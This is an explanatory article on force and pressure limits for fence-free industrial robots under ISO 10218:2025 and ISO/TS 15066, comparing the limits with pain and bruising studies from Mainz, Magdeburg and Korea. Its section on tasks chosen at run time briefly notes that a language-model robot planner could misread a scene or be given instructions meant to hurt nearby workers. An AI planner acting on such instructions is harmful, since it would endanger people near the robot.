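# Power and force limits for collaborative robots as a bound on injury

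## Power and force limiting in robot safety standards

Power and force limiting (PFL) is a way to protect people who work next to an industrial robot. The robot may touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below the limits set for the part of the body it touches. These are called pain-onset limits because they come from tests of the force and pressure at which people begin to feel pain. An integrator, the firm that combines a robot arm with its gripper, workpieces and surroundings, uses PFL when it wants to do without a fence.

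A conventional industrial robot needs no power and force limits because it works behind a fence, and opening the gate stops it, so nobody is within reach while the arm moves. Without a fence, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, careful path planning and collision-avoidance software still leave a residual chance of contact, because people move unpredictably. Fence-free robots therefore need a limit on how hard they may touch a person. Firms accept this problem because fence-free arms are flexible enough for short production runs, and smaller companies have rarely had the money for a large dedicated line.

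Three other methods protect people without a fence, but only PFL deals with the robot running into someone. Under a monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space, and a safety circuit checks that it stays still. In hand guiding, the operator chooses to touch the robot, leading the arm by a handle, and the arm moves only while the operator holds down an enabling switch. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before that distance becomes too short.

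The Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, a trade body's guide to the method, states the aim that incidental contact "shall not result in pain or injury". The limits address pain directly, but address injury only on the assumption that pain begins at a lower force.

### Force, pressure and kinds of contact

Force is the total push, measured in newtons (one newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram object). Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on. A thumb that presses a drawing pin into a board with 20 newtons exerts the same force at both ends of the pin. The pressure is 20 N/cm² at the head, which has an area of one square centimetre, but 2,000 N/cm² at the tip, which has an area of one square millimetre. This is why the pin pierces the board without piercing the thumb.

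Power and force limiting (PFL) sets limits on both force and pressure, and a contact must stay within both. If the pressure is even across the contact area A, then F = p × A, and both limits are reached together at an area of F_max / p_max. The pressure limit is reached first on smaller areas, and the force limit on larger ones. For example, ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft report on contact with moving machinery in general, allows 43 N and 54 N/cm² for one group of slow contacts, so the two limits meet at about 0.8 cm², an area smaller than a fingertip. For robots, IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* associates the pressure limits with the edges of tools and workpieces, and the force limits with the arm and padded surfaces.

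The limits also depend on how long contact lasts. Transient contact is a brief blow, under half a second, after which the body part can move away. Quasi-static contact is slow or lasting pressure. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots, who led the ISO working group on industrial robot safety, compares transient contact to a bump or knock and quasi-static contact to clamping. People tolerate more in a brief blow, so the limits for transient contact are higher, at least double the quasi-static ones according to Zanella and colleagues.

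Real collisions do not always fit one category. Often an arm strikes and then keeps pressing, so a single event has a transient phase and a quasi-static one. An arm may also strike a hand lying flat on a workbench. Even if the blow lasts only a few hundredths of a second, this is trapped contact, because something behind the body part keeps it from recoiling. The higher allowance for impacts on a free body part is then not appropriate.

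The last variable is the shape of the surface. Blunt contact involves something broad or padded, such as the arm of a sofa. Semi-sharp contact involves a small surface with rounded edges, such as the corner of a phone. Sharp contact involves edges and points, such as a kitchen knife or the tip of a screwdriver, and the pain-onset limits do not cover it. A blade cuts skin at forces that a person would not notice from a flat surface, so a force reading well under the limit is no evidence that a sharp contact is safe. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, uses the same terms in *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, which reports force and pressure limits for blunt and semi-sharp impacts. Integrators can often make a contact blunter by rounding the edges, enlarging the contact area or adding a soft cover. The current standard names all three measures, according to *Evolution of Safety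 Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), which compares the old and new editions.

### From ISO 10218:2011 to ISO 10218:2025

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer delivers it, and Part 2 covers what an integrator builds with it. Part 1 dates from 2006, and Part 2 first appeared in 2011 together with a revised Part 1. A short section of the 2011 Part 2 named four methods: the monitored stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting (PFL). Hartmann and colleagues found no technical detail in that section on how to implement them, and it gave integrators no numbers for PFL.

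In Germany, a guidance sheet from DGUV helped fill the gap with its own annex of biomechanical limit values. It also announced that a coming ISO specification would be used in a revision of ISO 10218. ISO published that specification, ISO/TS 15066, in February 2016 as *Robots and robotic devices*. It gave force and pressure values for 29 areas of the body, drawn largely from pain tests at the University of Mainz. A technical specification ranks below a full standard, and ISO typically issues one while a field is still developing. For nearly a decade, integrators used ISO 10218 for general requirements and ISO/TS 15066 for anything collaborative.

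The revision of ISO 10218 took almost eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). ISO published both new parts in February 2025 and moved most of the content of ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2. ISO still lists ISO/TS 15066 as published, with a note from June 2025 that it is due for revision. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the German standards body's project register, records a project for a successor on "biomechanical thresholds and data" that began in the same month. The thresholds could therefore change without a revision of ISO 10218.

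The most visible change in 2025 was that ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from both parts of the standard. Manufacturers and users apply that term, or "cobot", to light arms with rounded housings and built-in force sensing. Under the new text, only an application can be collaborative. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second part of the standard, defines a robot application as a machine made up of the robot with its gripper or tool, the workpieces, the task program, and the supporting machinery and equipment. A collaborative application is one that has been assessed, together with its workspace, for use near people.

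Certifying a robot arm alone cannot show whether an application is safe, because the danger also depends on what the arm handles. Nelson Shea asked whether a weak, force-limited robot that handles a knife makes an acceptable collaborative application. The same arm, with the same motor limits, might also hand out paper cups. ISO makes a similar comparison in its introduction, between a small harmful load such as a hot metal bolt and a large harmless one such as a box of paper tissues. Zanella and colleagues warn that people who believe a cobot is safe by design may leave out protective measures their task needs.

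PFL also gained its own section, 5.14.6, in the requirements of Part 2, which covers how to assess transient and quasi-static contact and reduce the risk from each. The old specification's table of limit values moved to Annex M, "Limits for quasi-static and transient contact". Zanella and colleagues describe the methods and limits as unchanged, and Hartmann and colleagues also report that ISO retained the values.

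### What an informative annex requires

ISO standards contain normative and informative text. Normative text states requirements that anyone claiming compliance must meet. Informative text offers explanation, examples or data to help readers meet those requirements, but adds none of its own. The table of contents marks each annex as normative or informative. The British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025), whose text is identical to ISO's, classifies the parts relevant to PFL and its nearest alternative as follows.

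| Place in ISO 10218-2:2025 | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5.14.6 | Power and force limiting | Normative |
| Section 6.3.3 | Verification and validation of biomechanical limits | Normative |
| Annex C | Required performance of safety functions | Normative |
| Annex L | Separation distance for speed and separation monitoring | Normative |
| Annex M | Limits for quasi-static and transient contact | Informative |
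| Annex N | Validation of PFL applications | Informative |

Secondary accounts blur the difference between the mandatory method and the informative pain values. Hartmann and colleagues write that the 2025 edition turned methods once seen as supplementary or recommended into mandatory parts of the standard, and in their abstract they refer to the "normative integration" of ISO/TS 15066. This is correct for the method but not for the pain values, which are in Annex M, an annex they themselves describe as informative. They add that section 5.14.6.1 refers to the annex, which in their view makes it an essential reference for anyone who sets up a robot's safety functions (the monitored limits and stops that act whatever the task program commands). This is a fair description of practice, though a reference from a requirement does not by itself make a table of data binding. In Annex L, by contrast,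 ISO made the distance calculation for speed and separation monitoring binding.

The distinction matters legally for an integrator in Europe. The EU's Machinery Directive sets out essential safety requirements in general terms, and a manufacturer may satisfy them in any way that works. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a machine built to one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) put both parts of ISO 10218:2025 on the list of harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. Both parts have European editions, although Hartmann and colleagues describe the new Part 1 as a global document without mandatory regional endorsement. The Commission withdraws the current list on 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive.

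The presumption of conformity applies only to normative clauses. A table at the front of the European edition matches each essential requirement to the clauses that cover it. For "risks related to moving parts", the table lists section 5.14, on collaborative applications, and several other clauses. The table does not list any annexes.

An integrator who skipped the contact assessment or never verified the forces would not comply with the standard. Choosing a different forearm limit from the one in Annex M would not in itself be a breach, but the integrator would need evidence for the chosen figure, and an inspector or a court would very probably compare it with Annex M. Few integrators have their own pain data, so in practice most will use the published values and treat them as if they were binding. It matters more for safety that an application can stay within every limit in Annex M and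 still fail the standard, because the requirements also cover the tool, the layout and the places where a person could be caught.

### When the task is chosen at run time

Power and force limiting (PFL) depends on someone assessing the application before it starts work. The integrator knows which part the gripper will hold, where the arm will pass and which body areas it might touch, and measures or calculates the contacts on that basis. Hartmann and colleagues report that the instruction handbook for a PFL application must state the contact areas, biomechanical limits and effective masses. Effective mass is the mass that the robot or the body part brings to a collision, at the point and in the direction of contact. The handbook's figures are for a known tool on a known path. The task program is by definition part of the application, so a different program makes a different application, at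 least if it changes what the robot holds or where it goes. ISO also limits Part 2 to intended use and to specified misuse that the integrator could reasonably foresee.

A language-driven planner does not fit easily into this scheme. It is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in camera images, that turns an instruction such as "clear the bench" into a sequence of robot actions. The planner composes the task program at run time for whatever objects are on the bench, which could include a sponge or a box cutter. It may misread the scene, or someone may give it instructions meant to hurt people nearby. The limits on the arm's force and speed can stay in place because they need not depend on the planner's output. However, the assessment on which those limits rely covered particular tools, workpieces and paths, which leaves open what the limits still bound when the task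 is settled only at run time.

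## How the pain limits were measured on people

How well the limits protect people from injury depends on how accurate the numbers are. The pressure limits come from tests on volunteers at the University of Mainz, and the force limits from a survey of older literature. Other laboratories have since repeated and extended the tests, and found that over most of the body, pain begins at lower loads than ISO allows.

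### The Mainz study

DGUV funded the Mainz study, project FP 317, and DGUV's occupational safety institute built the apparatus. A DGUV project summary, *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, describes a sample of 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal workers. The researchers tested 29 points on the body, from the forehead to the calf, in three rounds of measurement.

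The researchers used an algometer, which pushes a plunger against the body and records the force. The plunger had a square face, 14 mm on each side, with well-rounded edges. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the researchers held the body part still and increased the force slowly and almost evenly, by 2 to 5 newtons per second, until the volunteer pressed a button. DGUV defines the pain threshold as the point at which a growing feeling of pressure first becomes pain. A thin sensor film on the plunger recorded how the pressure varied across its face, and the highest reading counted as the peak pressure.

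Pain thresholds varied widely between volunteers. At the chewing muscle of the jaw, the median volunteer reported pain at a peak pressure of 66 N/cm², but one in ten reported it by 34 N/cm² and another one in ten only above 182 N/cm². The corresponding figures for the pad of the index finger were 185, 84 and 341 N/cm². Men and metal workers had higher thresholds than the other volunteers, while age made little difference.

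The plunger produced only semi-sharp, quasi-static contact, so the results apply only to that kind of contact. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) trace only the specification's pressure limits for this kind of contact to Mainz. They describe the limits for blunt surfaces as preliminary estimates from the literature and say ISO intended to replace them once it had better data.

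DGUV's accounts differ on which limits came from the project. *Pain threshold map* credits it with both force and pressure limits, whereas *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) mentions only pressure values selected for the standards. The measurements support the second account. At the chewing muscle, nine in ten Mainz volunteers had reported pain by 26 N, so the specification's force limit of 65 N there cannot have come from the middle of the Mainz force readings.

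### The limits by body region

*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists the specification's quasi-static limits for all 29 points. Where the table below gives a range, points within that region have different pressure limits.

| Body region | Force limit (N) | Pressure limit (N/cm²) | Multiplier for transient contact |
|---|---|---|---|
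| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | none |
| Face | 65 | 110 | none |
| Neck | 150 | 140–210 | 2 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 160–210 | 2 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 2 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 2 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 210 | 2 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 190–220 | 2 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 180–190 | 2 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 2 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 | 2 |
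| Lower legs | 130 | 210–220 | 2 |

Behrens and colleagues caution that pain sensitivity varies even within a small area of skin, so a limit is strictly valid only for the spot where it was measured. Integrators nevertheless apply these limits to whole body regions.

For transient contact, ISO doubles the quasi-static limits. A robot may press on a person's chest with up to 140 N or strike it with up to 280 N. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) cites Japanese experiments from the 1990s as evidence that people tolerate more force in a brief blow. The Mainz researchers never struck anyone, so the factor of two is not based on their data. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the factor comes from the literature.

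The specification sets no multiplier for blows to the skull, forehead and face because ISO treats them as a critical zone, where integrators should prevent contact wherever they reasonably can. Later measurements suggest that doubling the slow-pressing limit would also have been too generous there. With a blunt surface, Behrens and colleagues found a forehead limit of 107 N for slow pressing and 142 N for a blow, a ratio of 1.3. At the temple the ratio was about 1.5.

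### What the 75th percentile means

ISO aims for contact without pain, but Behrens and Pliske report that both ISO and the earlier DGUV guidance sheet set the pressure limit at the third quartile, or 75th percentile, of the measured pain thresholds. This means that about three in four subjects had reported pain at or below the limit.

The forehead figures in Behrens and colleagues show the effect. They tested 11 people with a plunger the same size as the one in Mainz. The mean pain threshold was 82 N/cm², with a standard deviation of 57, but the 75th percentile was 113 N/cm². Behrens and Pliske give the raw readings for the same group. Half the tests had ended in pain by 64 N/cm², and three-quarters by 110. ISO's forehead limit is higher still, at 130 N/cm².

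Behrens and colleagues also fitted a curve, the log-logistic distribution, from which anyone can calculate the load for a different percentile. If q is the share of people who have reported pain, the load is

y = e^(β₀ + β₁x) × (q / (1 − q))^α

Here x is the share of men in the workforce, β₁ measures how far men's thresholds differ from women's, β₀ sets the general level, and α describes how widely people vary. For slow, semi-sharp contact on the forehead, the fitted values are β₀ = 4.22, β₁ = 0 and α = 0.46. The first factor, which is the median, is then about 68 N/cm². At q = 0.75, the second factor is 3^0.46, or about 1.66, so the product is 113 N/cm².

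The same equation gives a stricter limit of about 41 N/cm² if three in four people are to be spared pain, and about 25 N/cm² if nine in ten are. It predicts that about 80% of people would report pain at ISO's 130 N/cm². These figures are rough because they come from 11 people, but the limit depends heavily on the percentile chosen.

That choice is easier to defend if the limits are really meant to prevent injury. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) explains that ISO used pain because nobody had accurate data on mild injuries, which are hard to study ethically, and because pain begins at a lower load than injury. Han and colleagues (2024) justify the 75th percentile on the grounds that their tests caused very few mild injuries. The subjects were also reporting the first slight pain, and none had to endure it for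 long. This is a reasonable case for using the limits to guard against injury, but it does not support telling workers that a compliant robot will not hurt them.

The percentile argument strictly applies only to the pressure limits. ISO's force limits don't come from a single group of subjects, so nobody knew what share of people would feel pain at those forces until someone tested those forces on people.

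### The Magdeburg study

Behrens and colleagues measured the pain limits at the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, with doctors from the city's university. DGUV funded the work. The team tested 112 people of working age, 68 men and 44 women, in stages between 2015 and 2019. The tests covered 28 of the 29 body points. The doctors excluded the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it, and a subject might have lost consciousness and fallen.

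For slow pressing, the researchers used the same algometer design as in Mainz. A person turned a crank to push the plunger forward, and the subject released the load with a hand switch at the first slight pain. For blows, they built a pendulum that swung a mass of about 6.5 or 16.5 kg against the body at up to 1.25 m/s. They raised the speed in steps of 0.05 m/s, or 0.01 m/s on the head, until the subject said "stop". Nobody can interrupt a blow, so the true threshold lies between the last painless blow and the first painful one, and the researchers took the midpoint. Subjects wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so they would not tense their muscles before a blow.

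Each apparatus had an aluminium square, 14 mm on each side, for semi-sharp contact and a foam disc, 30 mm across, for blunt contact. The tests produced about 29,000 readings and the first measured set of pain thresholds for all four combinations of blunt or semi-sharp and slow or sudden contact.

The difference between men's and women's pain limits was statistically significant in 45 of the 96 combinations of body point and contact type. It was large at the breastbone, where the fitted equation gives a 75th percentile for slow, blunt contact of about 51 N in an all-female workforce and 97 N in an all-male one. Behrens and colleagues based their proposed limits on a workforce that is 70% male, which gives 79 N. A plant that employs mostly women would need a lower limit to stay at the same percentile.

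The table compares the specification's limits for the chest, abdomen and shoulder with those proposed in Magdeburg. Each cell lists the specification's value first.

| Body point | Quasi-static force (N) | Quasi-static pressure (N/cm²) | Transient force (N) | Transient pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 140 / 80 | 120 / 50 | 280 / 110 | 240 / 80 |
| Chest muscle | 140 / 60 | 170 / 50 | 280 / 110 | 340 / 70 |
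| Abdomen | 110 / 60 | 140 / 50 | 220 / 90 | 280 / 60 |
| Shoulder joint | 210 / 60 | 160 / 60 | 420 / 100 | 320 / 100 |

The older limits are higher in every cell, by a factor of between 1.75 and almost 5. The raw readings support the same conclusion without any curve fitting. Behrens and Pliske list 200 slow tests with the foam disc on the shoulder joint, and in every one the subject reported pain at or below 168 N, while ISO allows 210 N.

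For slow contact elsewhere on the body, ISO's pressure limits are looser at every point than those Behrens and colleagues propose. ISO's force limits are also looser on the head, trunk, arms and thighs, but slightly stricter on the shin and most of the hand. For example, ISO allows 140 N on the hand, while they propose 150 or 160 N for the fingers, palm and back of the hand.

The Magdeburg study also tested the factor of two. On average, subjects tolerated 1.8 times as much force in a blow as in slow pressing with the blunt surface, and 2.8 times as much pressure with the semi-sharp one, so doubling is about right for force and conservative for pressure. But the ratios ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 for blunt contact and from 1.4 to 5.6 for semi-sharp contact. At the pad of the index finger, the blunt limit rose from 151 N in slow pressing to 391 N in a blow. At the deltoid, the muscle over the outside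 of the shoulder, it rose only from 97 N to 115 N, so doubling the quasi-static limit there permits blows that hurt most people.

The proposed limits also have weaknesses. The semi-sharp, quasi-static values come from a control group of only 11 people, compared with 100 in Mainz. At the forehead, the 95% confidence interval runs from 57 to 252 N/cm², which includes ISO's 130. The intervals for the breastbone (33 to 73), abdomen (37 to 81) and shoulder joint (42 to 93) all lie well below ISO's values, so those differences are probably not due to chance alone. Behrens and colleagues also had no accepted design for the foam disc, and they do not claim that it resembles the surface of a real robot.

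The neck values are guesses based on limits for other parts of the body. In 2019, Behrens and Pliske multiplied the chewing muscle limits by 1.1, which gave 30 N/cm² for slow contact. In 2022, Behrens and colleagues multiplied the temple limits by 1.2, which gave 60 N/cm². Both are far below ISO's 140 N/cm², but an estimate that doubles depending on which body part it is scaled from is a weak basis for a limit on such a vulnerable area.

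### Why the Mainz pressures are so high

The 11 people in the control group took the same kind of test as the Mainz volunteers so that the two laboratories could compare results. The forces agreed fairly well, but the pressures did not. At the chewing muscle, the median force at which people reported pain was 15 N in Mainz and 14 N in Magdeburg. The median peak pressure was 66 N/cm² in Mainz and 26 N/cm² in Magdeburg, although the plungers were the same size.

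Behrens and colleagues compared the 90th percentiles at 24 sites, after adjusting their own figures to the Mainz mix of men and women. The Mainz pressures were on average almost three times as high as those from Magdeburg. The gap was largest at the abdomen, with 335 N/cm² in Mainz and 49 N/cm² in Magdeburg. Soft tissue on the abdomen spreads a load fairly evenly, so if even one square centimetre of the plunger carried 335 N/cm², the total force should have been about 335 N, but the Mainz researchers reported 36 N.

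The pendulum tests also cast doubt on the Mainz pressure limits. Behrens and Pliske's pressure limits for blows were lower than the Mainz limits for slow pressing at 19 of the 29 body points. If both sets of limits were right, a blow at those points would cause pain at a lower pressure than a slow squeeze would. All the other evidence, including the forces from the same tests, shows the opposite. Behrens and Pliske concluded that the Mainz pressures do not represent people's pain thresholds, and they recommended their own values for future standards.

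Nobody has shown whether anything went wrong. One possible source of error is the sensor film, which did not cover all of the plunger's rounded edges, so both laboratories estimated the missing pressures. Behrens and colleagues began a computer simulation to check their estimates but ran out of money, and they admit that the estimates may be wrong. However, they scaled the pressures to add up to the measured force, which limits how far off the result can be.

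They also suspect a labelling error in a later journal article by the Mainz researchers, because its 80th-percentile pressures match the 90th-percentile values in an earlier public report. The DGUV project summary supports this for at least the chewing muscle, where it gives 182 N/cm² as the 90th percentile and the article gives the same figure as the 80th. The mistake probably did not reach the specification. ISO's limit for that muscle is 110 N/cm², which lies between the Mainz median of 66 and the 90th percentile of 182, about where a 75th percentile should fall.

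The doubt about the pressures matters more because, if the Mainz film read too high, a robot that an integrator correctly measures at ISO's limit presses harder than the Mainz volunteers tolerated. In 38 tests on the abdomen in the Magdeburg control group, the highest reading was 131 N/cm², so every subject reported pain before the pressure reached the 140 N/cm² that ISO allows.

### The Korean studies

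Measurements at Kyung Hee University in South Korea provide a check on the German ones. Park and colleagues tested 90 men aged 20 to 50 at 15 body points, using a plunger with the same area as the one in Mainz. Han and colleagues later tested 40 men aged 20 to 29 at all 29 points. The table gives the 75th percentile of the pressure at which pain began in slow contact, in N/cm².

| Body point | ISO/TS 15066 | Behrens and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Han and colleagues (2022) |
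|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 113 | 124 | 61 |
| Shoulder joint | 160 | 62 | 93 | 53 |
| Chest muscle | 170 | 52 | 95 | 26 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 54 | 91 | 39 |
| Back of the hand | 190 | 171 | 234 | 148 |

ISO's limits for the shoulder, chest and abdomen are well above all three sets of measurements. Its limit for the back of the hand falls within the range of those measurements. Park and colleagues found pain thresholds below ISO's limits at all of their 15 points except the back of the hand.

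The newer studies also disagree with one another, partly because the researchers asked subjects to report different levels of pain. Park and colleagues told their subjects to stop at 4 or 5 on a ten-point scale, which they described as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. Behrens and colleagues asked for the first slight pain. Age may also matter. Park and colleagues found thresholds up to a third lower in men under 30 than in older men, and every subject in the 2022 study was under 30. Pain thresholds, and the limits derived from them, evidently depend on the instructions and the sample as well as the body part.

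Han and colleagues also kept pressing after the first pain, until the subject could hardly endure more or felt that continuing might cause injury. They called this the maximum bearable pain. On the fingertips, three-quarters of the men had reached it by a little over 500 N, far above ISO's limit of 140 N. On the pelvis, three-quarters had reached it by 178 N, and ISO allows 180 N. On the abdomen, the figure was 149 N, and the limit is 110 N. ISO's limits can therefore leave a wide margin below the maximum bearable pain on the hand but little or none on the trunk.

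Han and colleagues suggest basing the limits on maximum bearable pain, so that robots can work faster with what they consider little extra risk. This would give up the aim of painless contact, and its merit would depend on how far the loads that cause such pain are below those that cause injury.

The university's researchers tested blows in a separate trial, published in 2024 with Behrens as a co-author. They swung a pendulum of about 13 kg at the deltoid and thigh of 37 men, raising the speed from 0.8 m/s until the subject reported pain, up to 2 m/s. Unlike in Magdeburg, the limb was free to move. They used two aluminium surfaces, a cylinder with a radius of 40 mm and a wedge with an edge radius of 5 mm. The pressure film gave no reliable readings in such short contacts, so they reported only force.

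Three-quarters of the men had reported pain on the deltoid by 272 N with the cylinder and by 168 N with the wedge. ISO's transient limit there is 300 N, and the Magdeburg value is 115 N. On the thigh, the corresponding forces were 311 N with the cylinder and 255 N with the wedge, compared with 440 N from ISO and 204 N from Magdeburg. The Magdeburg limits may therefore be stricter than necessary when a broad surface strikes a free arm. ISO's deltoid limit is nearly right for that case but too high for the wedge, at almost twice the measured force. Han and colleagues attribute the difference between the two laboratories' results mainly to the strapped limbs and smaller contact area in Magdeburg, and they doubt that a single force limit per body part can cover robots of every shape.

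### The size of the contact surface

A small experiment from Magdeburg raises a further difficulty about shape. For *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (2026), Lucas, Behrens and colleagues pressed three square plungers, with sides of 7, 14 and 24 mm, against six points on the arms and hands of 11 men. If pain depends on pressure for small contact areas and on total force for larger ones, the largest plunger should need at least as much force as the others to cause pain.

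The medium-sized plunger needed the most force to cause pain at all six points. Just above the elbow, the mean force at the onset of pain was 20 N with the small plunger, 64 N with the medium one and 32 N with the large one. The researchers numbed the skin with an anaesthetic cream to separate pain in the skin from pain in deeper tissue. Subjects then tolerated significantly more force with the small and large plungers, but the cream made no clear difference with the medium one. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the load shifts from the skin to deeper tissue as the contact area grows, but they leave the mechanism for further study.

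Mainz, Magdeburg, and Park and colleagues all used the middle plunger. If the result holds, much of the evidence on semi-sharp contact comes from a size at which people tolerate unusually high forces, and a somewhat larger tool could hurt at half the force. The result needs repeating before anyone changes a limit because of it, since the sample was small and the operator raised the force by hand and knew which plunger was in use. The 2019 control group also averaged only 38 N at the same spot with the middle plunger, which would make the difference between the middle and large plungers much smaller.

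### Whether newer values have entered a standard

ISO 10218-2:2025 includes none of these newer measurements and keeps the values from ISO/TS 15066. In 2019, Behrens and Pliske submitted their values for inclusion, and in 2022 Behrens and colleagues set out their proposals as a table for ISO/TS 15066. In July 2026, Lucas and colleagues still cited ISO/TS 15066 as the rule for collisions. The planned successor on biomechanical thresholds would be the natural place to change the values.

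Because Annex M is informative rather than mandatory, integrators can already adopt the Magdeburg limits for the trunk and arms and cite the 2022 study as evidence. They have little commercial reason to do so, because lower limits generally mean a slower robot.

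## How far the pain limits lie below injury

The claim that ISO's pain limits also prevent injury is inferred from the assumption that pain begins before tissue damage. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2023) write in *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries* that standards bodies relied on this assumption although nobody had verified it.

The inference works for one person at that person's own pain threshold. But ISO's limits apply to everyone, and over much of the body they exceed the loads at which most people report pain. Whether the limits prevent injury therefore depends on how much further the load can rise after pain begins before it injures tissue. Someone who feels pain at a third of the limit, for example, is safe at the limit only if their tissue can bear three times the load that first hurt.

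### Tests that continued until a bruise appeared

None of the 112 subjects in the Magdeburg pain study suffered even slight injury, and none noticed that the tested spots had become more tender. The doctors had required the tests to start with the arms and legs, and they allowed tests on weaker areas such as the abdomen only after the results showed that pain begins well below the forces that injure. The study is good evidence that pain begins before injury, but weaker evidence about ISO's limits, because the subjects stopped at their first slight pain, which on the trunk was usually far below what ISO allows.

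Measuring the margin between the pain limits and injury requires striking people until they bruise. Behrens and Elkmann (2014) proposed such tests and argued that limits should be based on the onset of injury. The pilot used a weighted pendulum. According to Design World's *Collisions with Robots* (2014), the conditions for stopping were the first swelling or bruising, or the subject's pain threshold. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) describes three pilot groups of 14, 4 and 3 people. The researchers struck them on the upper arm, forearm and back of the hand, and waited more than seven days before each harder blow.

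In 2022, Behrens and colleagues used early results of this kind to estimate that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the pain-onset limit. They also cited work by Desmoulin and Anderson, who study bruises for forensic purposes. In an earlier feasibility test, reported in *Contusion Mechanics* (2007), Desmoulin and Anderson dropped a mass down a pipe onto a small impactor resting on a person's limb. They struck each region of the limb once and looked for a bruise 24 hours later. The chance of a bruise reached 50% at an energy of 3.2 joules, or at an impulse (force added up over the duration of the blow) of 5.9 newton-seconds.

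A 6.5 kg mass, like the lighter Magdeburg pendulum, has a kinetic energy of 3.2 joules when it moves at about 1 m/s. Converting that energy into a force or pressure limit requires knowing the contact area and how far the tissue deforms. Half of all blows at that energy leave a bruise, so it is too high for a safety limit. Behrens and colleagues counted the 2014 pilot as the only injury-onset study with more than one subject, so the factor of three is based on very few people.

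Two filmed blows from the injury tests suggest that the arm can take much more force than ISO allows, at least from a broad surface. In both, a mass of about 16.5 kg struck at roughly 1 m/s. One blow peaked at 928 N and 80 N/cm², the other at 292 N and 366 N/cm². ISO permits between 280 and 320 N for a blow to the arm or hand, so the first blow reached about three times the permitted force. The subjects rated their pain at 3 and 4, on a scale that usually runs to 10, and Behrens and Elkmann list no injury for either.

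However, Behrens and Elkmann write in the same presentation that the thresholds for pain exceed those for injury, in both force and pressure. Taken literally, this means that people bruise before they feel pain. The presentation does not explain the statement, which may be a slip, since the 2022 article gives the opposite order. Behrens and Elkmann also found that examining the skin by eye missed injuries that magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) was better at detecting. This weakens the Magdeburg result a little, because the researchers there relied on visible damage and tenderness.

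In a 2023 article, Behrens and colleagues tested the assumption directly. They struck 22 people at four points on the hand and arm, raising the intensity over several weeks until a bruise or swelling appeared. They then used a statistical model to estimate the load at which a quarter of people would be injured, and compared it with existing pain limits. The pain limits gave suitable protection, "albeit not for all body locations". Even where a pain limit does not exceed that load, up to one person in four could still bruise at the limit. The number of subjects and the body points closely match those of the 2019 pilot groups, so the two accounts probably describe the same series of tests.

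The evidence for slow pressing is more reassuring. Han and colleagues pressed on 40 young men until they reached their maximum bearable pain. At least a day later, they photographed the skin and graded redness separately from burst capillaries. They also asked about lingering pain after one to two days. Very few of the men had even minor bruising. At the pelvis, the men reached their maximum bearable pain close to ISO's limit, so a slow squeeze at the limit can hurt badly without leaving a mark. Older skin may bruise more easily, though.

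In a sports medicine study, *An experimental model of contusion injury in humans*, Barnes, Lomiwes and colleagues (2022) deliberately injured men's thighs by dropping weights on them. The impacts, at about 1,690 N, caused swelling inside the muscle and a loss of strength. ISO permits 440 N for a blow to the thigh, about a quarter of that force. The experiment shows that 1,690 N is enough to injure a thigh, but a much smaller force might be enough too.

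### Applying the factor of three to ISO's limits

The estimate that injury begins at three times the pain-onset limit allows a rough check on ISO's values. The table below compares ISO's force limit for transient contact with three times the limits that Behrens and colleagues proposed in 2022 for blows from a blunt surface.

| Body point | Proposed pain limit (N) | Three times that limit (N) | ISO limit (N) |
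|---|---|---|---|
| Base of the neck | 70 | 210 | 300 |
| Shoulder joint | 100 | 300 | 420 |
| Deltoid | 110 | 330 | 300 |
| Chest muscle | 110 | 330 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 90 | 270 | 220 |
| Forearm muscle | 170 | 510 | 320 |
| Thigh | 200 | 600 | 440 |
| Back of the hand | 250 | 750 | 280 |

On the back of the hand, the estimated onset of injury is more than two and a half times ISO's limit. On the deltoid it is only 10% higher, and at the shoulder joint and the base of the neck it is below ISO's limit. The pressure limits are less protective on the trunk. ISO allows 340 N/cm² in a blow to the chest muscle and 280 N/cm² in a blow to the abdomen, while three times the proposed pain limits would be 210 and 180 N/cm².

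These comparisons are no more reliable than the factor of three, which nobody has tested on the neck, chest or abdomen. The Korean pendulum tests suggested that the pain limits in the table may be too strict when a broad surface strikes a free arm, so the margin there may be wider. Even so, the margin for a blunt blow is probably ample on the hand and may be very small around the shoulder and neck.

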